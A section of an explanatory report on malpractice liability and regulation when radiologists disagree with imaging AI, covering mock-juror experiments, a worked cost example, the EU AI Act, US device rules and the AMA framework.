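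Wu recommends that trainees interpret a scan before they see the AI's assessment, and that they study cases in which the AI was wrong. Reading first keeps them in practice and lets a supervisor see how well they read alone. A hospital could use these first readings to track their progress, but improvement wouldn't prove that AI was harmless, because trainees normally get better with time. To test that, the hospital would need to compare them with trainees who had read similar scans without AI.

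## Legal liability and official rules when doctor and AI disagree

Most safeguards for imaging AI end with a doctor checking the output and signing the report, and that signature makes the doctor an obvious person to sue. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, explains that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that opaque software makes it harder to show what caused an error. About a third of the teleradiologists in Del Gaizo's survey felt legally vulnerable if they overrode their AI. The law affects how safe the software is if that fear changes how doctors use its output.

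### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. As AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes, 652 people read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Each person saw one of five versions of the story, chosen at random, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who said no, and so sided with the patient:

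| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; participants learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; participants learned that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Although the radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in every version, a correct AI flag raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that also missed the abnormality did not clearly protect the radiologist.

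It is reasonable to judge someone more harshly for dismissing a warning than for missing something without one, but how much more harshly should depend on how often the warnings are right. In the earlier example of a bleed detector, the radiologist disagreed with 97 flags, only two of which marked real bleeds. A jury would hear about one of those two bleeds but not about the 95 flags she correctly dismissed.

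Telling participants about the AI's false alarms helped the defence a lot in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share who sided against the radiologist by less than 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group, so a defence lawyer can't rely on an error rate to persuade a jury.

Bernstein thinks the error rates helped radiologists because people tend to assume that AI is never wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure. Someone who hears that only one in 100 of a tool's negative results is wrong learns that the tool is very good, and may conclude that any bleed it missed must have been hard to see. If people reason this way, error rates won't always help radiologists. A jury that learned that only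 5% of a tool's flags were false might be even less forgiving of a doctor who dismissed one. The experiment tested only one figure of each kind, so it can't show whether this is true.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November news report for Axios, gives the same percentages for the AI flags, so it does not independently confirm the result. It also reports that Bernstein's group has found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk.

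### The same pull in Germany

German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether German physicians judge a colleague the same way American laypeople do. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

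Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table arranges the averages by the dose she received:

| Dose the patient received | What the AI had recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
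|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | The other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All three groups gave higher average ratings to the doctor who followed the AI's recommendation, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. The differences in the German physicians' ratings of the standard dose and the German adults' ratings of the non-standard dose could easily be due to chance. Among US adults, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses.

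The US results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), for which Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer presented the same scenario to 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI and may even encourage them to follow it. That encouragement could make doctors less likely to ignore good advice, but it could also increase over-reliance.

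The study also suggests that the pressure to follow AI is not unique to American juries. But it was about a drug dose rather than a scan, and the physicians came from four academic hospitals, so they may not resemble court-appointed experts.

### Mock juries and real verdicts

Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and reach a decision together, whereas study participants only read a short account of a case and answer a question. Expert testimony could weaken the effect of an AI flag, because a good witness can explain why radiologists dismiss so many flags.

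Jury deliberation could also strengthen the effect of an AI flag. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from people who thought like the participants in the brain bleed case. At least seven would start on the patient's side in about 56% of juries without AI in the case, and in about 92% with an AI flag. A modest shift in individual opinions can change the starting majority in many juries, though the first majority doesn't always win.

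Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents on how AI might change liability in fields like radiology. The law firm Hogan Lovells finds little case law on the duty of care, causation or the division of blame when patients sue over AI tools (Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*). There is no leading verdict yet on a radiologist's liability if she overrules imaging software and turns out to be wrong.

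The sums at stake are large even without AI. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* reports a verdict against a radiologist who missed a mass on a woman's breast-screening scans two years in a row. The report mentions no software, but it says the woman's husband had refused several settlement offers that would have barred him from discussing the case. If patients accept such terms in cases that involve AI, precedents may be slow to appear, because other doctors and courts will learn nothing from those cases.

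### What a cautious radiologist would do

Suppose a radiologist sees no bleed on a head scan that the AI has flagged. She can overrule the flag and call the scan clear, or follow it and order another scan. Assume that one missed bleed in ten ends in a trial, that losing costs her $1 million in total, and that a needless scan costs her $200 in time and trouble. These figures are invented. If she overrules a correct flag and the case goes to trial, assume she has a 72.9% chance of losing, as in the mock-jury experiment:

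| Chance that the flag is right | Expected cost to her of overruling it | Expected cost to her of following it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,460 | $200 |
| 32% | $23,300 | $140 |
| 90% | $65,600 | $20 |

She is better off following the flag in every row, even though the first tool's flags are nearly always wrong when she disagrees with them. She would overrule a flag only if the chance of a bleed were below about 1 in 370. If following a wrong flag did her no harm, she would follow every flag that had any chance of being right.

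The extra blame that jurors attach to overruling AI accounts for only a small part of the pressure. With the 56.3% figure from the version without AI, her limit would still be about 1 in 280. Most of the pressure arises because a missed bleed can cost her a great deal, while the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost of a needless scan.

A record of the flag may matter more than how jurors feel about AI. The patient's lawyer could use a stored flag as evidence, and if that tripled the chance that a missed bleed ended in court, the radiologist's limit would fall to about 1 in 1,100. Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress in the profession.

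An earlier experiment by the Brown researchers suggests that such records change how radiologists read. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) reports that radiologists agreed with the AI more often, and made more false positive and false negative errors, when they were told that its result would stay in the patient's file. Bernstein and Baird suspected that the radiologists were afraid. Baird told the newspaper that having correctly disagreed with the AI many times would not help a doctor who had one mistake on file.

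Hospitals need a record of the AI's output and the radiologist's first reading to detect over-reliance, but the same record may make her more likely to follow the AI. A hospital could store the monitoring data outside the patient's file, but local law would determine whether a court could still demand it.

The incentive is weaker when the AI finds nothing. If a radiologist sees something faint but accepts the AI's negative result, she can still lose in court. In the experiment, half of the participants sided with the patient even though the AI had also missed the bleed. Liability therefore seems more likely to cause needless scans than the missed cancers that Alberdi and Taib studied. The exception is a tool known to be very accurate, which gives her some legal protection for accepting a negative result. Only a third of participants blamed the radiologist once they heard about the tool's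 1% error rate.

Fear of lawsuits may still do some good if it makes radiologists take a second look when the AI disagrees with them. They will find more bleeds than if they dismissed every conflicting flag, and if Bernstein's group is right about double-checking, they will also be safer in court. If their department doesn't give them time to do this, they can protect themselves more easily by ordering another scan.

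### Europe names automation bias in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the article calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

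These duties do not yet apply to imaging AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The date is fixed, so late technical standards alone won't move it again.

The amendment leaves most imaging AI within the law's scope. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the law covers medical devices that are AI systems, or that use AI as a safety component, if a notified body has to assess them. That includes nearly all software that interprets scans. The amendment also narrows "safety component" to exclude AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. This change matters more for software inside a scanner than for a detection tool, which is itself a medical device.

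Products already on sale may remain exempt from the oversight duty for much longer. Legal 500 explains that a system placed on the market before August 2028 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities are treated differently. A hospital could therefore use two similar tools in 2029, with Article 14 applying to only one. A maker might also delay a major improvement to keep an older product outside the new rules.

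What the duty requires could also change. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already protects people as well as or better than the AI Act, so that the Act's matching requirements can be limited. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's note written before the amendment was final.

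Since February 2025, European organisations that use AI, including hospitals, have had to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)). For a radiology department, this could mean teaching doctors how often its tools are wrong and on which kinds of scan.

Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it, though. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists rated wrong advice as worse than correct advice and still followed much of it. A department can train everyone about the bias and satisfy the law without reducing the number of bleeds its doctors miss. To find out whether the training works, the department would have to compare doctors' first and final readings, both before and after the training.

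### What American rules require after clearance

American law treats software that analyses medical images more strictly than some other software that advises doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support programs are not medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Image-analysis software cannot use this exemption.

The FDA has refused to exempt radiology products from 510(k) review, which means it does not accept a radiologist's check as a substitute for testing before sale.

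That check matters much more after clearance. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. These rules suit equipment that breaks but work poorly for software that misses one more cancer in 20. A missed cancer may not surface for years, and even then the hospital may blame the reader rather than the tool. A hospital can comply with these rules without measuring a tool's accuracy on its own patients.

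The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices contains two risk scales. They would be a sensible basis for deciding how closely to monitor a tool after clearance, but a discussion paper imposes no legal obligations. Most practices still depend on the manufacturer's assurances, as the American College of Radiology warned.

### What doctors' organisations want

The American Medical Association's (AMA) October 2026 framework covers "agentic" AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that, before adoption, providers should define the AI's task and intended patients, examine the evidence that it works, and decide what it may do and under whose supervision. After adoption, they should keep reviewing the evidence and the supervision. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that in June the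 AMA had also called for audits of AI decision support every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

None of this is binding. The main duties and requests compare as follows:

| | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI literacy | Makers and hospitals train their staff | Yes, already |
| EU AI Act: Article 14 | Makers design tools that people can oversee and overrule | From August 2028, for new or significantly changed devices |
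| US device reporting | Makers and hospitals report serious harm | Yes, already |
| AMA framework and audit policy | Providers check the evidence before use and keep reviewing it; regular audits | No |

Doctors also want the law to change. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, clear liability frameworks ranked first among the regulatory actions that physicians thought would build trust in AI. In November, the association's House of Delegates voted to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

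Protecting doctors who overrule AI would remove much of the pressure to follow incorrect flags. But blanket protection would also cover a radiologist who dismisses every flag without looking. A better law might protect radiologists only if they record that they re-examined the image and why they disagreed. That would encourage them to take a second look, which is what makes a second opinion useful, although they might start to write the same sentence every time.

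Making vendors liable for defects would leave many ordinary errors uncovered. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses 5 bleeds in 50 even when it works as its maker promised. A patient with one of those 5 might struggle to show that the product was defective, and would still find it easier to sue the radiologist who trusted the result.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for such errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Neither answer includes the hospital, which may have chosen the tool, set its threshold and decided whether to test it locally.

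The AMA framework would assign accountability more fairly, according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a radiologist should be accountable for missing a visible bleed that she never looked for. But if the hospital knew that the tool missed many small bleeds and didn't tell her, or gave her no time to check the tool's flags, the hospital should bear much of the responsibility.
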